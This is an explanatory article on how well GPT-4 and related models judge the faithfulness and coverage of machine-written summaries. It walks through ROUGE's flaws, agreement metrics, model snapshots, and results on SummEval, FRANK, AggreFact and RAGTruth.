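# How reliably GPT-4 judges the faithfulness and coverage of abstractive summaries

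## What the judge is asked to do and how its answers are scored

Abstractive summarisation means writing a shorter version of a text in new words, whereas extractive summarisation copies whole sentences from the source. An abstractive summariser merges sentences, paraphrases and generalises, and each of these steps can change the meaning or lose something important. Checking summaries by hand is slow and expensive, so since 2023 researchers and developers have often used a language model instead, in many cases OpenAI's GPT-4 or one of its successors. They give the model the source, the summary and instructions, and record its answer. A model in this role is called a judge, whichever model wrote the summary.

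A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it, a property many papers call factual consistency. Its coverage, which many papers call completeness, is the share of the source's key content that it includes. How well GPT-4 judges either property depends on the wording of the prompt, how success is measured and which version of GPT-4 is used.

### Why counting shared words fails

When language-model judges arrived, the dominant automatic measure was ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference, which is a summary that a person wrote for the same source. It does not compare the summary with the source itself. *Abstractive Summarization of Large Document Collections Using GPT* (2023) gives the formulas for the simplest variant, ROUGE-1. Recall is the number of shared words divided by the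 number of words in the reference, and precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the new summary.

Take an invented news item:

> Tarnley Bridge closed on Monday after engineers found cracks in two of its steel supports. The council expects repairs to take eight months. Buses will use the Mill Road crossing until the bridge reopens. The bridge opened in 1931 and carries about 12,000 vehicles a day.

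Suppose the reference is "Tarnley Bridge closed on Monday because of cracks". The false summary "Tarnley Bridge opened on Monday because of cracks" shares seven of its eight words with the reference, so it scores 0.875 on both recall and precision. The correct summary "Damaged supports have shut the crossing since Monday" shares only one of its eight words, so both scores are 0.125.

Real systems produce the same pattern. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had won the election, and its summary still scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. Across summaries of 500 articles, ROUGE variants had correlations of 0.16 to 0.20 with human labels of faithfulness, where 0 means no relation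 and 1 means a perfect one. A classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another had a correlation of 0.43 with the same labels.

The references are a problem too. In XSum, a widely used set of BBC articles, the "reference summary" is the article's own introductory sentence, which often contains details that the rest of the article never repeats. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate these references like any other summary, and only 37% passed as faithful. They also tested ROUGE-L, a ROUGE variant based on the longest word sequence that a summary shares with its reference. On XSum, its correlation with human ratings of faithfulness was −0.27, meaning that systems whose summaries were closer to the references tended to be less faithful. On CNN/DailyMail, which has better references, ROUGE-L's correlation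 with human ratings was 0.54 for faithfulness and 0.72 for relevance. The team then paid freelance writers for new XSum references, and ROUGE-L correlated much better with the human ratings.

ROUGE can still roughly rank systems by content when the references are good. But even a good reference is only one of many acceptable summaries. *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020) points out that the designers of such metrics expected several references per source, while newer datasets such as CNN/DailyMail supply one. A judge that reads the source can check faithfulness without a reference.

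### Faithfulness is different from truth

A summary is faithful if its source supports what it says, whether or not that is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of difficult summaries, gives the example of a passage that claims water has a smell. A summary of it that says "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful. A less contrived case comes from the Goldsmith article, which never gives the year of the mayoral election. Both the BBC's own summary and one system's output added "2016", which is correct but not supported by the article.

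An unfaithful statement either contradicts the source, which is called an intrinsic error, or adds something that the source neither contains nor contradicts, which is called an extrinsic error. "Repairs to Tarnley Bridge will take six months" is an intrinsic error, and "The council will charge a toll when the bridge reopens" is an extrinsic one. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as containing an error when all three annotators marked at least one word in common. In the output of four systems from before the era of large language models, 17% to 20% of summaries had an intrinsic error and 63% to 72% had an extrinsic one. Even for the best system, over 90% of the extrinsic errors were also factually wrong.

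The definitions vary between papers, and this affects the scores. Maynez and colleagues count any misuse of source material as an intrinsic error, even a harmless one. Their example is a journalist's summary that refers to "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them. Bao and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" for outright contradiction. They label an addition "benign" when world knowledge or common sense supports it and a reader would accept it. When they score automatic detectors, they count a summary as clean if its only fault is a benign addition. A strict judge that flags such a summary is therefore marked wrong, even though it applied the definition of faithfulness correctly. Researchers have not settled whether true additions are faults. Maynez and colleagues argue for accepting them if they improve the summary, but many readers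 would want the stricter rule for a medical or legal document.

### Coverage

Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve. As Maynez and colleagues note, the first sentence of any document always follows from the document, so a program that copies it will pass every faithfulness check. Here are two summaries of the Tarnley item:

> A. Tarnley Bridge opened in 1931 and carries about 12,000 vehicles a day.

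> B. Tarnley Bridge has closed after engineers found cracks in its supports. Repairs will take six months, and buses will use Mill Road.

To measure coverage, someone first lists the key facts, which are short statements of what a good summary of this source should include. A reasonable list has four: the bridge has closed, cracks are the reason, repairs will take eight months, and buses will use Mill Road. Summary A makes two claims, which are short statements that a reader can check against the source. The source supports both, so A is wholly faithful, but it covers none of the four key facts. Summary B makes four claims, of which the source supports three, and it covers three of the key facts. Most readers would learn more from B, but a judge told to check only faithfulness should pass A and reject B.

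An omission is a key fact that is missing from a summary. Omissions are harder to identify than false claims because the summary contains no wrong words to point to, and because people can disagree about which facts are key. For example, an editor interested in traffic might have listed the 12,000 vehicles as a key fact.

Many human-rating studies use relevance, a looser notion than coverage. A relevant summary is usually defined as one that contains all and only the important points, so padding lowers relevance but not coverage. High relevance scores are therefore weak evidence that a judge detects omissions.

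### Ways of asking

The most common request is for a holistic score, a single rating of the whole summary, usually from 1 to 5. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, tested this and other forms of request on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a predecessor of GPT-4. They kept their prompts as close as they could to the instructions given to human annotators. Their scoring prompt names four qualities, gives the article and the summary, and asks for a rating of each quality from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

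Other teams ask for the score differently. The template in *Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) allows only a whole number in reply. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked for one sentence of reasoning before the score. They also tried a multiple-choice version with a fixed description for each of the five options, so that bad reasoning from the model could not affect the score. Whatever the wording, a faithfulness score of 4 does not show whether any claim is wrong, or which one.

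With a comparison prompt, the judge reads two summaries of one source and chooses the better one. Shen and colleagues allowed ties and ran every comparison twice with the order reversed, in case the model favoured whichever summary came first. This choice only ranks the summaries against each other, so the better one may still be unfaithful.

The most direct way to judge faithfulness is with a yes/no verdict. Gao and colleagues gave the judge an article and one sentence of the summary and asked: "Is the sentence supported by the article?" A developer can ask the same question about the whole summary or about each separate claim. Checking each claim shows where the error is, but the developer then has to combine the answers. Under a strict rule, one unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful, so summary B fails. If the score is the share of supported claims, B gets 75%. Bao and colleagues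 apply the strict rule to their human labels, giving each summary the worst label that an annotator assigned to any part of it.

A key-fact check tests whether the summary includes the source's main content. Gao and colleagues gave the judge a summary and a numbered list of up to 16 content units, drawn from a reference summary, and asked whether a reader could infer each unit from the summary. This imitates the Pyramid method, a 2004 procedure for human annotators. The prompt doesn't include the article, so the check cannot detect that a summary has omitted something if it isn't on the list.

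### Comparing the judge with people

When both the judge and the human annotators give scores, researchers report the correlation between the two sets. All the common correlation measures range from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1.

- Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line.
- Spearman correlation replaces the scores with ranks first, so only the order counts.
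- Kendall's tau takes every possible pair of summaries, subtracts the share of pairs that the judge and the people order differently from the share that they order the same way, and in its usual variant corrects for ties.

Different correlation measures can give different numbers for the same data. If a judge ranks four summaries as people do except for swapping two neighbours, it gets five of the six pairs right. Kendall's tau is then (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, while Spearman's correlation is 0.80. None of these measures detects a constant bias. If people give the summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, every correlation is 1, even though each of the judge's scores is one point too high.

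The level of the comparison matters even more. A sample-level correlation compares summaries of the same article and averages the results over articles. A system-level correlation compares the average scores of the summarisation systems. Gao and colleagues compared gpt-3.5-turbo-0301's faithfulness scores with the expert ratings in the SummEval dataset and found a Spearman correlation of 0.435 at sample level and 0.833 at system level. Averaging removes much of the error in individual scores, which helps researchers rank systems but doesn't help a user check a single summary. System-level correlations are also based on few data points, often about a dozen systems.

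Human annotators also disagree with each other, and raw agreement percentages understate how much because some agreement happens by chance. If two annotators each label 90% of summaries faithful, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement and dividing the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. If these annotators agree on 91% of summaries, their kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction by comparing observed with expected disagreement, and it can handle more than two annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. On both measures, 1 means full agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

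People agree much less when a question is a matter of taste or degree. Bao and colleagues report an alpha of 0.748 for the clear-cut labels "consistent" and "unwanted", but 0.58 when "questionable" is a separate third class. When Zhang and colleagues asked which of two good summaries contained more information, alpha was 0.32. For overall preference it was 0.07, barely above chance. When people agree this little, a judge's low agreement with them is weak evidence that it judges badly.

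Yes/no verdicts need different measures. Sensitivity is the share of truly unfaithful summaries that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of truly faithful ones that it passes. (Some papers treat "faithful" as the class to detect, which swaps the two names.) Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead badly because most summaries are faithful. Suppose 90 out of 100 summaries are faithful, and compare a judge that passes everything with one that makes an effort:

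| | Passes everything | Flags 7 of 10 unfaithful, passes 72 of 90 faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 79% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 70% |
| Specificity | 100% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A judge that flags summaries at random with probability *p* has an expected sensitivity of *p* and an expected specificity of 1 − *p*, so guessing scores 50% on average, whatever the value of *p*. The measure treats missed errors and false alarms as equally serious, which may not suit a particular use. In the table, 18 of the second judge's 25 flags are false alarms.

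### Which models "GPT-4" refers to

In studies of summary evaluation, "GPT-4" can mean any of at least eight models. OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, which lets other software call them, and releases each model as one or more dated snapshots that are meant to stay fixed. The release dates in the table come from the tracking site endoflife.date, and most of the shutdown dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

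| Family and release | Snapshot | Standard API access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | gpt-4-0314 | ended 26 March 2026 |
| | gpt-4-0613 | ended 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | gpt-4-1106-preview, gpt-4-0125-preview | ended 26 March 2026 |
| | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | ended 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | ended 23 October 2026 |
| | gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | ends 14 January 2027 |

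In early December 2026, only the last two GPT-4o snapshots are still available. According to the November version of its page, OpenAI gave three months' notice of their retirement on 14 October, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in February (OpenAI, 2026).

Results for one model family do not carry over to another. On the same difficult summaries and with the same prompt template, Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracies of 53.5% for GPT-4, 57.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and 56.3% for GPT-4o. Even a family name can be too vague, because a name such as "gpt-4o" is an alias that OpenAI can point to different snapshots. A table that a user posted on OpenAI's developer forum, under the company's *Deprecation notice* of April 2026, shows "gpt-4o" pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. A June 2024 paper that identifies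 its judge only as "gpt-4o" must have used an older snapshot.

Shen and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by naming their GPT-4 judge as gpt-4-0314, a fixed snapshot, so the same model produced all of its verdicts. That snapshot is now gone. Other researchers can re-analyse the team's released data, but they cannot try a new prompt on the same judge, show it newer summaries or test whether it would give the same scores twice. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a retired model in some cases, but that is little help to most academic groups. It recommends gpt-5.6-sol as the substitute for gpt-4-0613, but a rerun on the substitute measures a different judge. Batista (2026) warns in *Fim de uma era*, a report on the October shutdown, that OpenAI does not guarantee that its recommended replacements will behave identically.

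## Agreement with human ratings of news summaries

Early tests of GPT-4 as a judge compared its scores with the human ratings in SummEval, a dataset of machine-written news summaries. On average, GPT-4 agreed with the human ratings more closely than earlier automatic measures did, but the agreement weakened as the summaries improved. On a second news dataset, FRANK, one team found almost no agreement between GPT-4 and people, while another reported correlations above 0.8.

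### The SummEval ratings

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, picked 100 articles at random from the CNN/DailyMail test set and gathered summaries of them from 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- Coherence is the quality of the sentences taken together: whether they build into an organised account of the topic.
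- Consistency is faithfulness under another name.
- Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences.
- Relevance is the selection of important content.

The raters had no list of key facts. Their definition of relevance included an instruction to penalise redundancy and excess information but did not mention omissions.

The crowd workers' ratings were of little use because they had a correlation close to 0 with the experts' ratings and tended to be similar on all four dimensions. For example, when one system wrote that an incident was "caught on camera camera camera", the experts lowered the summary's fluency score, but the crowd workers treated the repetition as a factual problem.

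The experts did not agree well at first either, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 after one round. In a second round they rechecked scores that were more than two points away from a colleague's, and alpha rose to 0.71. Because they could see each other's scores while rechecking, some of the increase may reflect deference, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. The experts still disagreed most on relevance and coherence, and later checks found mistakes in the consistency labels too.

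### G-Eval

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, developed a more elaborate way to obtain a holistic score. Their method, G-Eval, has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a prompt that describes the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The researcher adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and the model writes its own instructions. For coherence, it wrote that the judge should identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and then assign a score.
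3. The model receives the prompt, the generated steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form with a blank space for the score.
4. The final score is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by the probability that the model gives it.

The final score is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *s* over the scores from 1 to 5, where *p*(*s*) is the probability of score *s*. Suppose the model gives a summary a 3 with probability 0.1, a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.3. The final score is then 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2.

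The weighting addresses the problem of tied scores, which hide small differences in quality. Ties are common because language models usually answer in whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and often give most summaries the same number. OpenAI did not provide GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by collecting 20 replies for each summary, with the randomness setting turned up, and counting how often each score appeared.

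The table gives summary-level Spearman correlations with the SummEval ratings. UniEval is an earlier evaluator that uses a much smaller language model and treats each criterion as a question about the text.

| Method | Consistency | Relevance | Reported average of all four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.160 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| UniEval | 0.446 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
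| G-Eval with GPT-4 (snapshot not named) | 0.507 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

The 0.514 became the method's headline result, although the four GPT-4 figures in the paper average 0.536. Either figure reflects a lot of disagreement between GPT-4 and people. For relevance, Kendall's tau was 0.433. If there were no ties, this would mean that GPT-4 put about 72% of pairs of summaries in the same order as people did.

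The method's two new components contributed little. Without the generated steps, GPT-4's correlation fell from 0.507 to 0.493 for consistency and from 0.547 to 0.538 for relevance. Without the probability weighting, the correlations were 0.501 and 0.511. Removing the description from the prompt lowered the correlations more, to 0.421 and 0.479, which suggests that a clear statement of the criterion matters more than either component. Liu and colleagues also warned that G-Eval might favour machine-written summaries.

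### Choosing the better system

Shen and colleagues tested gpt-4-0314 on 1,200 SummEval summaries from 12 abstractive systems, using their prompt that asks for a reason before the score. The Spearman correlation between its scores and the experts' average was 0.556 for consistency (faithfulness to the source) and 0.448 for relevance. With the same prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 reached 0.423 and 0.448, so GPT-4 agreed more closely with the experts on consistency but not on relevance.

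The team also compared the summarisation systems in pairs to check whether GPT-4's scores produced the same winner as the experts' scores. For each of the 100 articles, the system with the higher-scoring summary gets one point, or both get half a point for a tie. The system with more points wins. The twelve systems form 66 pairs, and the two sets of scores produced the same winner in an average of 56 pairs across the four dimensions. They agreed on 53 pairs for consistency and 56 for relevance.

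Many of those pairs are easy because one system is much better than the other. To build a harder test, Shen and colleagues ranked the systems by their average human score and paired each one with its neighbour, which gave 11 pairs. GPT-4 picked the experts' winner in 6.75 of the 11 on average, and in 7 for both consistency and relevance. Shen and colleagues compare this with 3.67, the number expected from guessing at random among a win for either system and a tie. But the experts' ratings produced only one exact tie in 44 comparisons (11 pairs on four dimensions), so a coin toss would be right about 5.5 times out of 11, only slightly less often than GPT-4.

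In some of these pairs, the two systems barely differed. On consistency, for example, the experts' points split 49 to 51 between the systems Pegasus and T5. Another 100 articles could easily have reversed that order, so three experts and 100 articles may not be enough to rank systems this close, and a researcher shouldn't use GPT-4 to rank them either.

### Lower agreement on better summaries

A correlation over all 1,200 summaries mixes good systems with bad ones. To find out whether quality matters, Shen and colleagues defined a measure called meta-correlation. For each system, they calculated two numbers:

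- *Q* is the average human score of the system's 100 summaries.
- *P* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores for those same summaries.

The meta-correlation is the correlation between *Q* and *P* across the systems. A value near 0 means that the judge's agreement with human ratings doesn't vary with system quality, and a strongly negative value means that it falls as the summaries get better.

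For relevance, GPT-4 agreed less with the experts on systems they rated more highly (Spearman meta-correlation of −0.958). Its scores correlated at about 0.5 with the experts' scores for Bottom-Up and Improve-abs, whose average human scores were 3.38 and 3.15. For Pegasus, which the experts rated highest at 4.26, the correlation was 0.005. The result for consistency was less clear. The Spearman meta-correlation was −0.600, but the Pearson was only −0.103, and neither was statistically significant.

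The consistency figure excludes one system, Unified-ext-abs (2018), because GPT-4 gave all 100 of its summaries full marks for consistency, and a correlation cannot be calculated when one set of scores never varies. GPT-4's average for these summaries was only 0.04 points above the experts' average of 4.96, although Shen and colleagues present this as an extreme case of generosity.

This case points to a problem with the measure. When nearly all the human scores are at the top of the scale, even a few small errors can destroy the correlation. In the following invented example, the judge scores six summaries from each of two systems, and for each system it is wrong by one point on two summaries:

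| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 |
| Judge's scores | 1, 3, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Average size of error | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.87 | −0.20 |

The judge is equally accurate on both systems, but its correlation with human ratings is high for the weak system and negative for the strong one. With only these two systems, the meta-correlation would be −1.

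The SummEval consistency scores resemble the right-hand column. The experts gave seven of the 12 systems an average of at least 4.82. Summaries from those systems contain so few errors that they barely test whether GPT-4 would find one, so a low correlation for one of those systems is weak evidence for or against GPT-4 as a judge.

For relevance, however, it was GPT-4's scores that were bunched together, with averages between 4.62 and 4.97 for ten of the 12 systems. The experts' averages ranged from 3.15 to 4.26. Fast-abs-rl, for example, received 4.82 from GPT-4 and 3.52 from the experts. The experts' scores were about equally spread for every system, so the fall in agreement doesn't come from people disagreeing more about good summaries. With only 12 systems, the exact value of −0.958 is uncertain, but GPT-4 clearly failed to separate summaries that the experts did separate.

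Shen and colleagues also read some of the judge's reasons for its scores and found that it confused the criteria. When rating consistency, GPT-4 described one summary of a helicopter rescue as consistent with the article but gave it a 3 because it omitted the number of people involved and their injuries, which is a matter of coverage. The team did not count such cases for GPT-4, but for gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 they found irrelevant reasons in 42% of the consistency judgements for the weakest system and 10% of those for T5, one of the best. A low faithfulness score from such a judge may therefore mean only that the summary is incomplete.

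### Comparing two prompts as a warning sign

Because the judge's reliability varied between systems, Shen and colleagues looked for a way to predict it without collecting human ratings. They proposed scoring a system's summaries twice, once with the prompt that asks for a reason first and once with the multiple-choice prompt, and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation is above a chosen threshold, the developer accepts the judge's scores; otherwise, people should rate the summaries.

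The team tested this only on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. It worked fairly well for consistency. Across the 12 systems, the agreement between the two prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.685 with each prompt's agreement with the experts. Some of this correlation may come from the ceiling effect in the example above, because scores that barely vary lower both kinds of agreement.

The method failed for relevance, where the same correlations were 0.168 for the reason-first prompt and 0.091 for the multiple-choice prompt, and neither was statistically significant. It failed because the two prompts agreed with each other about equally well for every system, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.59, while the reason-first prompt's agreement with the experts ranged from 0.20 to 0.52. A model that misjudges importance in the same way under both prompts will look reliable on this test. Shen and colleagues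 also acknowledge that the right threshold is hard to choose and may differ between datasets.

### Contradictory results on FRANK

FRANK has many more unfaithful summaries than SummEval, so it should be a better test of faithfulness judgements. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) describes the dataset, which contains 1,250 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles from five systems and 1,000 summaries of XSum articles from four. Three crowd workers checked each sentence against the article and, if it was wrong, chose the type of error. Each summary's score is the share of its sentences that are correct, from 0 to 1. At least one error appeared in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries.

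In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023) asked gpt-4-0613 to rate the faithfulness of FRANK summaries from 1 to 5. The ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.09 and a Spearman correlation of 0.06 with the human labels. The researchers also had the model write a question about each summary, answer it from the article and compare the answers. This method's correlations were practically zero. They concluded that current language models had a fundamental limitation in assessing factuality.

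*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result with gpt-4-1106-preview, a GPT-4 Turbo snapshot. Its method scores coverage against key facts and, for faithfulness, has the judge label each summary sentence as correct or as one of eight types of error. The share of sentences labeled correct had a Pearson correlation of 0.833 and a Spearman correlation of 0.839 with the human scores.

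GPT-4 did no better here than the metric from *QAFactEval* (2021), an older and much smaller tool that generates questions from a summary, answers them from the article and checks whether those answers match the summary. The *QAFactEval* metric reached 0.841 and 0.813 in the comparison by Song and colleagues.

Three differences between the studies might explain the gap: the prompts, the samples and the way of calculating the correlation.

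The prompts differed. Fu and colleagues told the judge not to explain its score and showed it a single worked example, a faithful summary with a score of 5. FineSurE has the judge give a reason and a verdict for each sentence. But Song and colleagues also ran G-Eval on FRANK, and its holistic score had a Pearson correlation of 0.841 with the human labels. So asking for one overall rating doesn't eliminate the agreement, although Fu and colleagues' particular wording may have lowered it.

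Sample size explains even less of the gap between correlations of 0.8 and 0.1. Song and colleagues used 2,246 summaries, and Fu and colleagues used about 1,570, judging by their published p-values. With samples this large, a correlation is uncertain by only a few hundredths.

How the correlation was calculated matters much more. Song and colleagues pooled the CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries and calculated one plain correlation. Because the two datasets have such different error rates, a judge can do well by recognising which dataset a summary comes from. At the error rates above, a judge that passed every CNN/DailyMail summary and flagged every XSum summary without checking any facts would have a correlation of about 0.51 with the correct yes/no labels and a balanced accuracy of about 77%. The correlation would probably be higher with graded scores, since a three-sentence CNN/DailyMail summary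 with one bad sentence still scores 0.67.

Results for older metrics confirm that pooling the datasets has a large effect. The figures are Pearson correlations with the FRANK labels, taken from *QAFactEval* for the separate datasets and from Song and colleagues for the pooled data.

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail only | XSum only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.841 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.828 |
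| BARTScore | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.717 |

Each metric's correlation is higher when the two datasets are pooled than on either one alone. Comparisons of whole systems have the same problem. When Song and colleagues ranked FRANK's nine systems by average score, GPT-4's ranking correlated at 0.950 with the human ranking, and the ranking from ROUGE-2, which only counts shared word pairs, correlated at 0.947.

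Pagnoni and colleagues warned about this when they published the dataset. They recommended partial correlation, which removes the influence of other variables, in this case the dataset and the system that wrote the summary, before comparing two sets of scores. In effect, it shows whether the judge gives a summary a higher score than usual for its system when people do the same. *HaRiM+* (2022), which proposes another automatic metric, mentions the recommendation but uses ordinary correlation so that its experiments match those of other papers.

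Fu and colleagues did follow it, so their correlations would be lower than those of Song and colleagues even if the two judges had given identical scores. Older metrics also score poorly on this measure. Pagnoni and colleagues found partial Pearson correlations of 0.20 for FactCC, a classifier trained on artificial errors, and 0.14 for ROUGE-1.

The best of the XSum systems made errors in 83% of its summaries, and another made them in more than 96%. The human scores within such a system hardly vary, so the correlation is unstable for the same reason as in the invented example, although here the scores are at the bottom of the scale.

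Even so, 0.09 is surprisingly low, since it would place gpt-4-0613 below ROUGE-1. Controlling for the system does not always eliminate agreement. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, it lowered FactCC's correlation from 0.38 to a partial correlation of 0.36, and DAE's from 0.50 to 0.25. Liu and colleagues also tested G-Eval with GPT-4 on QAGS, a smaller dataset of summaries with human labels. Its Spearman correlation with those labels was 0.685 for summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 0.537 for summaries of XSum articles.

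Pooling therefore explains most of why the FineSurE figures are so high, but only part of why the other team's are so low. The correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 on QAGS are a more believable estimate of how well GPT-4 agrees with people within one news dataset. Calculating both kinds of correlation from the same GPT-4 verdicts would show how much of the difference comes from pooling, but each team published only one kind.

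### Which judgements are difficult

An LLM judge and human raters can give similar scores on average and still have trouble with different summaries. Cong, Hahn and colleagues studied this using SummEval in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (October 2026). They tested 17 open-weight models with 0.8 billion to 14 billion parameters as judges, but did not test GPT-4.

The team used a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical tool from educational testing that can separate the quality of a piece of work from the strictness of the person marking it. For two neighbouring scores, *c* and *c* + 1, the model assumes that

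log [P(*c* + 1) / P(*c*)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the rater, δ is how hard it is to score well on the dimension, and τ is how hard it is to move up from *c* to *c* + 1. The fitted model predicts an expected score for every rating. Cong and colleagues then took one summary and one dimension at a time and averaged the distances between the actual and expected scores. They call this average residual hardness. It is high when raters give scores that neither the summary's quality nor their usual strictness can explain, which often means that they disagree with each other.

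The team fitted one statistical model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings. The resulting estimates of summary quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.371. For residual hardness the correlation was only 0.089, so people and language models had trouble with largely different cases.

Cong and colleagues then called a case hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median. The table shows the share of hard cases on each dimension.

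| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for the language models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The language models had the most trouble judging consistency, both in absolute terms and compared with people. The team suggests that this is because the judge has to check each claim against the source. In line with this, the number of digits, sentences and negations in a summary helped predict which consistency cases were easy for people but hard for the models, though the predictions were only modestly better than chance.

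Residual hardness is an indirect measure and does not show that a verdict was wrong. The statistical model also gives each summary a single quality value for all four dimensions, so a clumsy but faithful summary can have a high residual for consistency even if every rater scored it correctly. That problem affects both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them. The makeup of the human group may be another weakness, because it included the five crowd workers whose ratings had almost no relation to the experts'. Cong and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the three experts and the seven language models that had at least 7 billion parameters. The correlation for quality rose to 0.688, but a gap of 26.2 percentage points remained on consistency.

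It is uncertain whether GPT-4 has the same difficulty. In the study by Shen and colleagues, gpt-4-0314 agreed with the experts more closely on consistency than on any other dimension, and stronger models seem to judge consistency better. On the XSum part of QAGS, Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval's Pearson correlation with human labels was 0.211 with text-davinci-003 and 0.558 with GPT-4.

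## Tests on summaries with labelled factual errors

Benchmarks with labelled errors directly measure how many unfaithful summaries GPT-4 misses, whereas a correlation with human ratings shows only whether it scores summaries roughly as people do. Annotators compare each summary with its source and label it faithful or unfaithful. GPT-4 then judges the same summaries, and the researchers count how often it disagrees with the labels. Most of these studies report balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

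GPT-4o scores between 80% and 85% on summaries of news and council meetings when it uses the prompt that scores best on average. The GPT-4 models score between 53% and 66% on summaries of passages that researchers chose because automatic checkers disagreed about them. The models also miss many errors in summaries of stories and novels.

### AggreFact, RAGTruth and TofuEval

In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), Tang, Goyal and colleagues built AggreFact by merging nine older datasets, including SummEval and FRANK. All the summaries are of CNN/DailyMail or XSum news articles. Crowd workers labelled some of the datasets, and trained annotators, graduate students or the researchers themselves labelled others. The labelling schemes ranged from a 1-to-5 score for the whole summary to a mark on each wrong word, and the team converted all the labels to "faithful" or "unfaithful".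 While removing duplicates, they found 100 summaries labelled differently in two datasets and corrected the labels by hand.

Tang, Goyal and colleagues sorted the summaries in AggreFact, which all come from systems older than ChatGPT, into three groups by the age of the system. On CNN/DailyMail, ChatGPT with a simple yes/no prompt had a balanced accuracy of 74.3% on the oldest group and 66.2% on the newest, which consists of summaries from the fine-tuned models BART, PEGASUS and T5. The average drop across the nine checkers in the study was about 10 points, but XSum showed no such trend. The team attributes the drop on CNN/DailyMail to obvious errors, such as repetition, that newer systems no longer make.

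*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has more recent summaries. Its nearly 18,000 texts from six language models include 5,658 summaries of 943 news articles. The models were gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, gpt-4-0613, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Annotators from a professional vendor, with degrees in English, communications or related fields, marked the exact words that the source did not support, even if those details might be true. Two annotators read each text, and they agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained an error. A third reviewed cases where the two differed considerably.

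About 30% of the RAGTruth summaries contain an error, but the rate varies by model, from 6% for gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 to 65% for Mistral-7B. A judge could therefore score well by recognising which model wrote a summary, just as it could in FRANK by recognising which dataset a summary came from. A judge that checked no facts, but flagged every summary by Mistral-7B and the smallest Llama 2 model and passed all the others, would have a balanced accuracy of about 71%.

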